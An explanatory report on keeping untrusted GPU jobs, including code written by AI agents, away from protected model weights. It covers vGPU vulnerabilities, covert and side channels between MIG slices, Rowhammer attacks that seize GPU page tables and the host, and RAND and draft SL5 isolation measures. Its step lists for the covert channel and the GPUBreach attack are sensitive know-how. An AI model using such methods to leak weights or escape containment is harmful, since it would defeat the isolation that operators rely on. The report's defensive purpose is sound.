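The simplest solution is to give the whole server to one virtual machine. Kata Containers describes a pod that receives eight GPUs and four switches together. NVIDIA's ordinary Kata setup requires all the GPUs in a server to go to a single virtual machine. But its related product for confidential computing, which also encrypts a guest's memory, supports virtual machines with one or several GPUs on servers with eight of NVIDIA's B300 cards, according to the company's release notes.

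Fly.io found that data-centre technicians had installed NVLink cables it had not authorised, according to the summary of Braun's talk. The summary reports no attack through the cables. But such cables could connect the GPUs of two customers whose virtual machines the host's software treated as fully separate, and checking the IOMMU settings would not reveal them. An operator therefore has to inspect the hardware too, or query each GPU for active links before assigning it to a customer.

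### vGPU brings the driver back to the host

vGPU suits jobs that don't need a whole card. Each virtual machine runs NVIDIA's guest driver. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, from a cloud software project, explains that the host needs an NVIDIA driver of its own as well. On older cards, up to the A100 and A30, this driver creates "mediated devices", which the hypervisor presents to guests as if they were separate GPUs.

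The host's part of the software includes the Virtual GPU Manager, which handles requests from all the guests. Guests have administrator control over the messages they send it, so a flaw in the manager can let a guest attack the host directly. NVIDIA has disclosed many such flaws:

| Flaw | Disclosed | Fault in the manager | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23284 | August 2025 | Stack buffer overflow | A malicious guest runs code |
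| CVE-2025-23290 | August 2025 | Exposed information | A guest reads measurements affected by other guests' work |
| CVE-2025-33220 | January 2026 | Use-after-free | A malicious guest takes over the hypervisor |
| CVE-2026-24200 | May 2026 | Use-after-free | An attacker runs code and gains privileges |
| CVE-2026-47574 | September 2026 | Not public | Critical, with a score of 9.9 |

GCVE (2025) records a score of 7.8 for CVE-2025-23284, in which a guest sends the manager more data than the reserved space can hold. The manager might then run the attacker's code. GCVE (2025) also describes a milder flaw, CVE-2025-23290, which reveals measurements that might help an attacker infer when a neighbour was busy but doesn't let the guest read the neighbour's memory.

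CVE-2025-33220, a use-after-free flaw, is the clearest example of the risk that vGPU adds. eSecurity Planet reports that a guest could use it to escape and compromise the hypervisor on VMware, XenServer, Red Hat and Ubuntu systems. NVIDIA knew of no attacks when it disclosed the flaw. Four months later, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24200 (GCVE-0-2026-24200)* (2026) described another use-after-free flaw in the same component.

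The most severe of these flaws is CVE-2026-47574, which HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) places in the Linux version of the manager. Under CVSS version 3.1, its score is high enough to imply that the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, as with the driver flaws that scored 8.8. Together, the counts from HardverFokusz.hu and Security NEXT imply that 13 of the bulletin's other vGPU flaws were high-severity and two were medium.

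The same flaw can also appear in both the guest and the host. CVE-2026-24187, the driver flaw that scored 8.8 in May, affected both the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager, according to GCVE. The host runs the manager with vGPU but not with passthrough, so with passthrough an attacker could exploit the flaw only inside the guest.

A vGPU guest still has its own kernel, so a flaw that affects only the guest's driver stays in the guest. vGPU also prevents a guest from controlling the whole card. These are advantages over an ordinary container, but they don't make vGPU a good substitute for passthrough when the code is untrusted.

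### What operators have done

Fly.io runs customers' containers in small virtual machines on its own servers and began work on GPU machines in 2022. Its article *We Were Wrong About GPUs* says GPUs "terrified our security team" because they move data in many directions and run whatever computation a customer chooses.

Fly.io normally used Firecracker, which could not pass a GPU to a guest, so it used Cloud Hypervisor for GPU machines. It put the GPUs in dedicated servers, away from customers who didn't need them, so that a guest that escaped its virtual machine would reach only other GPU customers. It also paid two security companies, Atredis and Tetrel, for large assessments.

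NVIDIA recommended an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, in which all customers would share one Linux kernel. Fly.io rejected this, although it would have been much quicker to build. It also spent months trying and failing to make vGPU work with Cloud Hypervisor. At one point its engineers edited NVIDIA's closed-source drivers so that they would treat the hypervisor as QEMU, which NVIDIA supported. Fly.io could not use MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, either, because it seemed to provide an identifier for the host's driver rather than a separate PCIe device that they could pass to a guest.

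Fly.io has since scaled back its GPU plans. It mainly blames weak demand, since most developers wanted to call a language model over the internet and didn't need their own GPU. Security work delayed the product and made it more expensive, but the company does not regret refusing to weaken its isolation. Its experience shows that a small provider can offer passthrough, though probably not cheaply.

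Larger providers, such as Google, and specialist companies also use the method. CloudRift uses it for consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, and for data-centre cards when a customer wants a whole one.

Support in open-source software has improved, but remains uneven:

| Software | GPU passthrough in 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kata Containers with QEMU | Supported by NVIDIA, with one or several GPUs | The host attaches cards only when the virtual machine starts |
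| Cloud Hypervisor | Supported, with a newer Linux interface added in version 52 | Direct transfers between GPUs need extra settings |
| Firecracker | Proposed in April and still under review in June | No snapshots, and no way to divide one card |

NVIDIA's support for Kata has changed quickly. An earlier version of its *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Firecracker's developers had tested their proposed code mainly with storage drives, so those tests do not prove that a large GPU would work reliably.

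### The costs

Passthrough can leave hardware idle because it assigns whole cards, so a job that needs a tenth of a GPU occupies all of it. Fly.io could not offer the small, cheap slices that it thought some developers would buy. Its dedicated servers were also "drastically less utilized" than its others because only GPU jobs could run on them, though the company gave no percentage. NVIDIA's Kata setup can also waste capacity, since a server configured for Kata can't run ordinary GPU containers. If all its cards must go to one virtual machine, a small job can leave most of them idle.

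Attaching a GPU also makes the guest's memory less flexible. A host normally allocates physical memory for a page only when the guest first uses it. Firecracker's early prototype instead reserved all of the guest's memory at the start if a device was attached, since the device might access any part of it without warning. This prevents the host from assigning guests more memory in total than it has, which is a common way to fit more of them onto a server.

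A document written for the cluster software Backend.AI, *kata containers feature parity analysis*, estimates that Kata adds 125 to 500 milliseconds to a container's start-up time, depending on the hypervisor. The estimate excludes the time needed to prepare a GPU and load its driver, so the delay for a GPU job will be longer. Even several seconds would matter little to a week-long training run, but they would matter much more to an AI agent that starts a new sandbox for every short task.

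Downloading the job's files may take longer than starting the virtual machine. In Kata Containers' GPU setup, each virtual machine downloads its own image, and the developers warn that Kubernetes may time out after its default two-minute limit. Their own configuration allows 20 minutes. Some services avoid slow starts by copying a saved snapshot of a machine that is ready to work. ShadowCurse's proposal forbids this for machines with passed-through devices because Firecracker cannot read or restore a GPU's internal state.

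GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange data. By default, the NVIDIA driver in a guest sends this data through a shared buffer in main memory rather than directly between cards over PCIe, because the server may not support direct transfers. Cloud Hypervisor lets an operator declare that direct transfers will work. Its documentation says this "drastically decreases" the delay but gives no measurement. The operator has to weigh this benefit against ACS, which sends traffic between cards through the IOMMU.

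NVLink avoids much of the slowdown if one virtual machine receives all the GPUs and switches in a server. A training run that spans several servers also needs fast network cards, which the host has to pass to the guest in the same way to keep most of their speed. Each card is another device that can use DMA, and the operator has to check its firmware and IOMMU group.

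## Can jobs that share GPU hardware be kept apart, and can the GPU attack the host?

NVIDIA's methods for sharing a GPU stop ordinary jobs from reading each other's memory, but none separates the jobs completely. In 2026 researchers passed information between two hardware partitions of one GPU and identified the language model that a neighbour was running. A program can also attack the host through the GPU. On an NVIDIA workstation card, an unprivileged program corrupted the card's memory and then took full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Nobody appears to have shown this attack on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most large training clusters use.

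### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

Apart from vGPU, NVIDIA offers three ways for several jobs to use one GPU.

With time-slicing, jobs take turns on the whole card. Software decides whose turn it is, and each job has its own page tables, which determine the memory it can reach. The jobs still share caches and memory chips. Google warns its customers against using time-slicing for untrusted jobs.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) makes better use of the card by running several processes at the same time. According to training material from OLCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, MPS provides limited isolation on older cards. Since the Volta generation, the hardware has kept memory separate for up to 48 processes per GPU. An operator can limit how many of the card's processing units each process uses, but not its use of the memory system.

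Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into up to seven slices. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says each slice has its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks, memory controllers and connections to the memory chips. NVIDIA also promises that a failure in one slice won't affect the others. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its Kubernetes service, and time-slicing only for experiments.

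| Method | How jobs use the card | What separates them | What they still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | In turn | Page tables | Caches, memory chips and the kernel driver |
| MPS | At the same time | Page tables | Caches, memory chips, the kernel driver and the effects of some errors |
| MIG | At the same time, in fixed slices | Page tables and separate memory hardware | The kernel driver, if the jobs run in containers, and some smaller hardware components |

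MIG divides the card into slices that share one kernel driver, so a container that exploits a flaw in the driver can take over the host and every other slice. Giving the slices to virtual machines through vGPU avoids this but exposes the vGPU manager to attack.

### Signals between MIG slices

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (*PAGE404*, 2026) showed in October that MIG slices can leak information even without a driver exploit. They tested NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines an Arm processor with a Hopper GPU that can read the processor's memory directly. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of that memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the busy page into the GPU's own memory to speed up repeated reads.

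The researchers found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all the MIG slices share them. Two cooperating programs in different slices can use the counters as a covert channel, a hidden way to pass information that the system is supposed to prevent:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
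3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If its counter has survived, the page moves to the GPU, and the receiver notices that reading it has become faster. If the page stays where it was, the receiver records a 1.

This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

A second channel used the driver. All the slices depend on the same driver code to move pages, so one program can delay another's page by giving the driver other work. The channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half the runs because the programs could not control the delays precisely.

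These speeds are high enough to leak a password or an encryption key, but very slow for leaking a large model. The times below ignore the extra data needed to correct errors, so real transfers would take longer.

| What the sender transmits | Size | At 8,500 bits per second | At 15,500 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A small file | 1 MB | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
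| A model with 1 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 2 GB | 22 days | 12 days |
| A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 140 GB | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |

The sender must also already be able to read the secret. The channel would therefore be most useful to an attacker whose program can read something valuable but has no network connection, while a neighbouring program has one. Even then, it would be too slow to carry a large set of weights.

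### What a neighbour can learn without help

A spy can also use these leaks as a side channel, without the victim's cooperation. Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran a program in one slice that repeatedly measured how long the driver took to move the program's pages. They then trained classifiers to recognise the pattern of delays that each victim program caused.

The best classifiers were nearly 94% accurate at identifying which of 25 CUDA programs was running, and did equally well with 20 language models. They also identified 25 CPU benchmarks that did not use the GPU with 89% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to memory management on the CPU, which can also delay the driver. Random guessing would have been right 4% or 5% of the time.

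Every victim program was in the classifiers' training data. An unfamiliar model would be harder to identify, and several active neighbours would probably make the pattern less clear. When the researchers trained a classifier on one cloud's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy on the language models fell to 72%. That is still high enough to be useful to an attacker, who could rent a similar machine and train a classifier on it.

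The delays also revealed roughly how much text a model had processed, but not what the text contained. For Google's small Gemma 3 1B model, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words). The test used only 20 prompts, which the model handled one at a time.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks do not require a shared NVLink connection, because competition for the driver is enough to cause measurable delays.

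The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, since both of their channels worked between separate MIG slices. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is fair for the side-channel attacks the researchers carried out, none of which recovered a prompt or a model weight. They suggest that a spy could also estimate, to within 5%, how many times a victim had used a region of memory, which might reveal more. But MIG is sold as a way to isolate jobs, and on a shared GH200 it does not hide which model a customer runs.

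The GH200 results may not apply to other GPUs, but earlier researchers had also found leaks between MIG slices, including one through a shared cache of address translations. NVIDIA could close the two new leaks by giving each slice its own counters and preventing one slice's requests from delaying another's. vGPU would give each customer a separate guest driver, but NVIDIA does not support it on Arm systems such as the GH200. The delays might also reappear in the vGPU manager.

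### How reading memory can change it

The *PAGE404* attacks let a program observe a neighbouring job without changing its data. Rowhammer is more dangerous because it lets a program change memory it has no permission to write.

Computers and GPUs store most of their working data in DRAM chips. Each bit is a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. If a program rapidly activates the same row thousands of times, neighbouring rows can lose charge, and some of their bits can flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

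The attacking program only reads its own memory, which every GPU job may do, so gVisor's nvproxy and other allowlists have nothing to refuse.

Memory makers have added a defence that detects unusually busy rows and refreshes their neighbours before any bits flip. Attackers get around it by activating many decoy rows, so that the chip fails to track the row used in the attack. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first successful attack of this kind on an NVIDIA GPU. It flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers used such flips to make machine-learning models less accurate, but had not yet gained control of the card.

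### From a flipped bit to all of the card's memory

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used the same weakness to attack the GPU's page tables, which are in the card's own memory. A program that can edit its own tables can give itself access to everything on the card.

The attacker first has to find bits that flip reliably. On an A6000, the researchers found 34, of which nine were in suitable positions, and the search took about three hours for each usable bit. The attack then has three stages:

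1. **Put a page table in the weak spot.** NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data. When the first region set aside for them is full, it takes more space from the memory that users' data also occupies. The attacker fills that region, frees the weak piece of memory at the right moment, and so leads the driver to put a new page table there.
2. **Flip a bit.** The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until an entry in the table changes and points to a different part of memory. If this is not a page that the attacker controls, the attacker rearranges the data and tries again, usually no more than three times.
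3. **Put another page table at the new address.** The altered entry now points to a page table. The attacker's program can edit that table as if it were ordinary data, and use it to reach any part of the card's memory.

Once the researchers had found a usable bit, these stages took less than 20 seconds. The attack worked while other processes shared the card through time-slicing or MPS. Both methods rely on page tables to separate jobs, so neither protects a job from someone who can rewrite those tables.

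In 1,000 runs of a program that exchanged encryption keys, the researchers recovered 44 complete keys, even though each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Model weights are much easier to copy because they stay in memory for as long as the model runs.

### From the card to the host

Each entry in a GPU page table also records whether an address is in the card's memory or the host's. The attacker can change this to make the GPU read and write host memory by DMA. The IOMMU limits this access to the areas the driver has shared with the card.

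Those shared areas are enough for an attack because the driver trusts what the GPU writes there. One of them holds a queue of messages from the GSP, the card's management processor. Each message includes its length, and some span several queue entries. The driver copies each message into a fixed-size buffer, but it did not check that the message would fit.

The attacker uses the GPU to replace a message in the queue with one that is too long. When the driver copies it, the extra data runs past the buffer and overwrites an adjacent record that specifies where the driver should write certain values. The driver then writes a number the attacker chose to an address the attacker chose in the kernel's memory. The researchers used this to give their own process administrator rights.

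The IOMMU worked correctly and stopped the GPU from reaching the kernel's private memory, but the driver has access to that memory and made the attacker's change. Lin and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. In some of these places, the checks existed only in test versions of the driver.

This part of the attack does not depend on Rowhammer. The researchers also ran it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips, and it worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. A flaw in the card's firmware that gave an attacker similar control over the GPU's memory could therefore also put the host at risk.

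With GPU passthrough, the same attack should give control of the guest but not the host.

The demonstration also depended on several conditions:

- The card had GDDR6 memory in which bits could be flipped.
- Its error correction was off.
- The attacker could use unified memory, which CUDA programs normally can. Some vGPU configurations turn it off.
- The attacker already knew certain addresses in the host's kernel. The researchers assumed that another side channel would reveal them.

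These conditions are realistic for some rented GPUs. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 or A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Turning error correction on uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, which replied that it might update its notice about Rowhammer. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. That would protect the host from this kind of attack, but jobs that share the GPU would still be exposed to each other.

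### How GPUThor defeated error correction

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer had been to turn on error correction (ECC). In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was true of the attacks known at the time, which flipped too few bits to overwhelm ECC.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to flip far more bits. Earlier GPU attacks activated the target's neighbours about as often as the decoys, because the GPU merged repeated requests for the same row into a single activation. The researchers avoided this by having different groups of threads request different parts of the row. They also found that the chip's Rowhammer defence acted much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, so they could hammer for longer before hiding the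 attack among decoys.

In tests with ECC off, this method flipped 57,247 bits in part of an A6000's memory, compared with 22 for the earlier method. The RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 were vulnerable too. The whole attack on an A6000, including the search for a usable bit, took just over a minute instead of about 22 hours.

ECC stores extra bits with the data and uses them to find and correct errors. The researchers' tests suggest that NVIDIA protects each block of 16 bytes separately on these cards. The result depends on how many bits flip in the same block:

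| Flipped bits in one block | What ECC does | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error | Nothing with that flip |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it, and the GPU stops | Crash the card, or use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stops |
| Three | Can mistake the error for a single flip and change a fourth bit | Keep running with corrupted data |

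The researchers tested attacks with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not let them enable it on the other three cards. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect.

Using the undetected error, they repeated the GPUBreach attack and gained administrator rights on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This shows that the two together can fail to protect the host, but the result depends on a single triple flip on one A6000. How often an attacker would find one on other A6000s is still largely unknown.

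Double flips were much more common, and 26 of the 94 were in positions the attacker could use. Because the GPU stops soon after a double flip, Lin and colleagues predicted where the damaged page-table entry would point and put another page table there in advance. They could then take over the host in less than a millisecond, but only with the IOMMU off. The 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops were too short for the more complicated attack on the driver's message queue.

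ECC still makes an attack much harder. With it on, the search for usable errors took about four days instead of less than a minute, and the final stage took up to two minutes more. An administrator is more likely to notice an attack that lasts several days, particularly if someone monitors the card's count of corrected errors. But that count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the attacker can read it too.

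An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has an easier task. With ECC on, hammering the A6000 caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every job on the card until someone reset the card. The researchers estimate that repeated attacks could make a cloud machine unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one memory bank in less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualified it for replacement under warranty.

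NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026) warned research centres that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem, and told administrators to check that both ECC and the IOMMU were on. That is still sensible advice for reducing the risk, but the GPUThor researchers also recommend that operators avoid sharing GPUs between customers and restrict untrusted CUDA programs.

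### Are data-centre GPUs vulnerable?

No published test appears to have flipped bits with Rowhammer in an NVIDIA GPU that uses HBM. *GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100 with HBM2e. GPUThor's stronger method also failed on an A30 with HBM2 and on several other cards with GDDR memory, including the L4, L40 and A10, which are common in data centres.

This is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues tried their patterns on only 1 GB of memory on each card in this second group. They suggest that the cards may have different defences that a more sophisticated pattern could defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. The A6000 is a reason for caution, because a better method raised its number of flips from a handful to tens of thousands within about a year.

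*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in a detailed study of six HBM2 chips, which shows that this type of memory is physically vulnerable. The study also found an undocumented defence in one modern chip. It used special test boards, which give much more direct control over the memory than a GPU program has, so it does not show that a customer's job could exploit the weakness on a GPU.

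Newer GPUs have more protection. HBM3 chips correct some errors internally, and the A100 and later server cards can confine many uncorrectable errors to the job that caused them, so other jobs keep running. Neither feature reliably stops an error that ECC fails to detect. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's 2025 notice suggests that GPUs from the Ampere to the Blackwell generation may be affected. GPUBreach lists the effect of its attack under MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

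Driver flaws are therefore a much better-documented danger than Rowhammer for operators with H100s or B200s. Rowhammer is a practical threat for operators who rent out A6000s, and better driver code would only partly remove it.

### What GPU confidential computing protects

NVIDIA also offers confidential computing on its Hopper and later GPUs. This feature is meant to protect a customer's data from the host's owner, so it doesn't replace a sandbox, which protects the host from the customer's code.

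A hospital might want to use confidential computing to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre without having to trust the provider's staff. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, and may have physical access to the machine. Confidential computing should still prevent that attacker from reading the customer's data or changing it unnoticed. It does not guarantee that the service will keep running, because whoever controls the host can turn it off.

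The GPU feature works together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. Intel and AMD both make processors that support this. The host passes the GPU to the virtual machine, and the protection then works roughly as follows:

1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's digital signatures on its firmware as it starts.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a secret, from which they derive encryption keys.
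3. The GPU produces a signed report that the customer can check to confirm that the card is genuine and in the right state.
4. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the code and data they exchange, because anyone who controls the host might intercept them.

Data inside the GPU is in plaintext, with hardware barriers to keep the host out. Anyone who takes over the virtual machine can still access the data, because that machine holds the keys and fully controls the GPU. Confidential computing therefore does not separate an untrusted job from a valuable model running in the same virtual machine.

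In this arrangement, the virtual machine and the IOMMU give the host some protection, as they do in ordinary passthrough. Encryption doesn't add to that protection, and it makes it harder for the host's owner to see what a suspicious customer is doing.

Confidential computing can help protect model weights in a confidential virtual machine when an attacker's job running outside that virtual machine escapes onto the host. Instead of simply reading the weights from memory, as they could on an ordinary host, the attacker would also have to defeat the encryption or find a flaw in the system that manages it.

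### What IBM and Ohio State found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined how much outsiders can verify about this system. They ran it on a server with H100 GPUs, recorded how NVIDIA's drivers communicated with the card, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and public descriptions.

The researchers found that customers can use the feature without changing their programs, but that it depends on a complicated and mostly closed design. NVIDIA has published some of the tools for checking the GPU's signed reports, but not the firmware that enforces much of the protection. Outsiders can confirm little about the design, including how work is divided inside the card. NVIDIA said in a talk that one security processor handles the set-up and the signed reports, but its patents assign those tasks to another. The researchers concluded that this discrepancy doesn't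 affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the card.

The study also found that data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU by several separately protected routes. Ordinary copies, unified memory, messages to the GSP and page-fault reports use different mechanisms and formats. NVIDIA added protection to each so that existing software would keep working, which makes the system easier to adopt. However, a mistake in any one route could expose data even if the others were secure.

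The researchers tested these routes and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. GPUBreach separately cites work showing that information about messages in the GPU's queues can leak under confidential computing. This is less serious than exposing the messages themselves, but a complicated design makes this kind of problem likely.

Confidential computing is also exposed to weaknesses in the processor's protection. Gu and colleagues list attacks on Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, some of which require firmware updates to fix. A customer therefore has to trust NVIDIA and the processor's maker, and rely on the provider to update a host that the customer is trying not to trust.

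## How should GPU jobs beside protected model weights be run today?

Unreviewed code should run on machines that never hold the weights, and it should get a GPU only if it needs one. If an organisation can't afford separate machines, the next best choice is a virtual machine with its own GPU. In a container, even one inside gVisor, a single flaw in NVIDIA's driver can give a job control of the host.

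A research cluster might have a dozen GPU servers and shared storage that holds a valuable model. Some staff train or study that model. Others submit jobs that include unreviewed code, such as a library downloaded that morning or a program an AI agent wrote overnight. One scheduler places all these jobs on the same servers.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What must fail for an escape | What the attacker then reaches | Cost to researchers |
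|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The kernel driver, the host's Linux kernel, or the toolkit if the attacker supplies the image | Everything on the host, including other jobs' models and the host's credentials | Almost none |
| Container in gVisor with nvproxy | Driver code behind a permitted command, the toolkit, or gVisor itself | Usually the same as from a plain container | Only some GPUs and exact driver versions work, and some tools fail |
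| Virtual machine with a passed-through GPU | The hypervisor, the IOMMU settings or the card's firmware | The host and its other virtual machines (a driver flaw alone gives only the guest) | Whole cards, slower starts, less flexible memory |
| vGPU or MIG slice | With vGPU, the manager on the host; with MIG in a container, the kernel driver | The host and every job on the card | A limited share of the card, and some features missing |
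| Separate machine that never holds weights | That machine's own sandbox, and then a credential, network route or file that leads to the weights | Only that machine, unless such a route exists | Extra hardware, copying of data, no direct use of the protected model |

Researchers have published attacks that fit several of these rows. CVE-2024-0132 and NVIDIAScape are flaws in the container toolkit, and Quarkslab's attack exploited the driver. HardverFokusz.hu places CVE-2026-47574 in the vGPU manager. Nazaraliyev and colleagues demonstrated timing attacks that leaked information between MIG slices without any escape.

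gVisor makes an escape less likely than a plain container does, but an escape through the driver has the same consequences. Passthrough is the only way to share a host in which no NVIDIA software on the host has to handle the job's requests. It still leaves the hypervisor, so it is risky to keep weights in the memory of a host that also runs hostile guests.

The delay from stronger isolation is small for long jobs. Google Cloud reports start-up times of less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for its small virtual machines. Each virtual machine also uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory. These virtual machines don't support GPUs, and one with a GPU would take longer to start.

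Organisations that mainly want to separate their own teams have made different choices. When planning its AI hardware, Synacktiv, a French security company, decided that teams would not share GPUs. The company described in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) separates its departments with MIG slices, network rules and personal access tokens. MIG is reasonable for separating colleagues who have little reason to attack the driver, but a poor defence against unreviewed code.

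### What RAND and the draft SL5 standard recommend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. SL4 should stop most operations by the leading state hackers, and SL5 should stop most operations that states treat as their top priorities.

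At SL3, a machine that stores the weights or the keys that protect them must not run less secure applications. On the example cluster, this rules out unreviewed jobs on any server that stores the weights, no matter how good the sandbox is.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, each able to hold even if the other fails completely. A container's namespaces, its seccomp filter and nvproxy are not independent, because an attacker who takes over the host's kernel through the driver can bypass all three. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU comes closer, since an attacker who exploits the driver still has to get past the hypervisor.

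In 2024, RAND recommended that SL4 systems keep weights on dedicated servers and have four independent security layers. It also recommended auditing the source code of all hardware used, and named GPUs as "a particularly large gap". The firmware on NVIDIA's cards is still closed-source.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 require. RAND offers the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard.

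A group that includes security specialists from AI labs has since drafted detailed requirements for SL5. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places every system that directly uses the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network with no outside connections. GPUs in an enclave run only code that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature. Research experiments carried out by AI models run outside the enclaves.

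The draft also requires GPUs that can deny the host access to their memory, so that an attacker who takes over the host still can't read a model. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell cards don't meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the CPU.

Signing code isn't enough to protect the weights either, because an attacker on the host might combine several approved GPU operations in an order that leaks them. One remedy in the draft is to approve only larger GPU programs that someone has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination.

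The draft builds on government guidance in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. One control requires organisations to divide a system into separate parts, with different racks, rooms or sites as suggested options for physical separation. According to another, hardware enforces separation more strongly than software does. These controls apply to computers in general, and Thiergart and colleagues supply the details for GPUs.

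### What AI laboratories do

The SL5 draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. The labs don't publish their levels, so this is one specialist's impression. If she was right, many labs were still introducing the rule about dedicated machines.

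Anthropic has published design principles for confidential inference, which means running a trained model inside hardware that protects both the model and the user's data. The paper describes two ways to include GPUs or similar chips. Either the chip supports the protection itself, or the system connects it to a protected environment in the CPU.

This approach suits a fixed program that answers users' requests. RAND says the protected environment should run only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed. An unreviewed research job doesn't meet that condition, so it has to run outside the environment.

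*Thomson* (2026), an account of how one developer trains its models, describes a main cluster, a GPU cluster and a third cluster for testing AI agents. The tests run model-written code, so the third cluster has no internet access and no route to internal systems. The developer chose to keep this code physically apart from routine training instead of relying on access rules alone.

### Keeping the job away from the weights

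Many unreviewed jobs, such as those of AI agents that edit software, don't need their own GPU. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can forward an agent's requests to a separate model server on the same machine or network, so the operator can leave the GPU out of the agent's sandbox.

The model server still handles the agent's text, so a flaw in the server could matter. But text requests are much simpler than the driver's interface, and the operator can log them and limit their number.

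Thiergart and colleagues suggest a related method for automated research. The most capable model stays in the enclave and writes a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside write and run the code. If that code escapes its sandbox, it reaches the less capable models' machines.

Jobs that need a GPU but not the weights can go to separate servers. On the example cluster, the owner could set aside two of the twelve. The separation can fail in less obvious ways, however:

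- **Shared credentials.** If the separate servers can mount the main storage or control the scheduler, an attacker who takes one over may not need another exploit. They need their own accounts, storage and network.
- **Files that come back.** If a researcher loads a Pickle model file from the separate servers on the protected cluster, unreviewed code can run there too. A format that stores only numbers avoids this.
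- **Moving the cards.** An attacker might have altered a GPU's firmware, so it is safest to keep the cards where they are.
- **Other secrets.** As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, valuable knowledge about AI methods is also in source code and experimental systems. A server without weights may still hold a training method that a competitor would like to steal.

The separate servers still need a sandbox to protect their users from one another. gVisor is a sensible choice here, because an attacker who gets past it doesn't reach the weights.

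### Jobs that have to read the weights

Some research code has to use the weights directly, for example to study what happens inside a model. A sandbox can't keep the weights from such a job, so it can only limit what data leaves with the results.

RAND suggests several ways to run these jobs at SL3. Researchers can use a small set of reviewed functions that don't reveal the weights, or work in a room with no outside connections or storage devices. They can also run any code on a server that strictly limits output. RAND would limit this last option to 100 people.

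RAND gives example limits of 400 KB an hour for a whole server and 1 GB a month for one researcher. It also suggests capping the number of accounts, perhaps at 50. The table shows how long a thief would need under these limits. The times are for a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per number, which the thief shrinks to 4 bits, leaving 250 GB to copy.

| Output limit | Time to copy 250 GB |
|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour for the whole server | 71 years |
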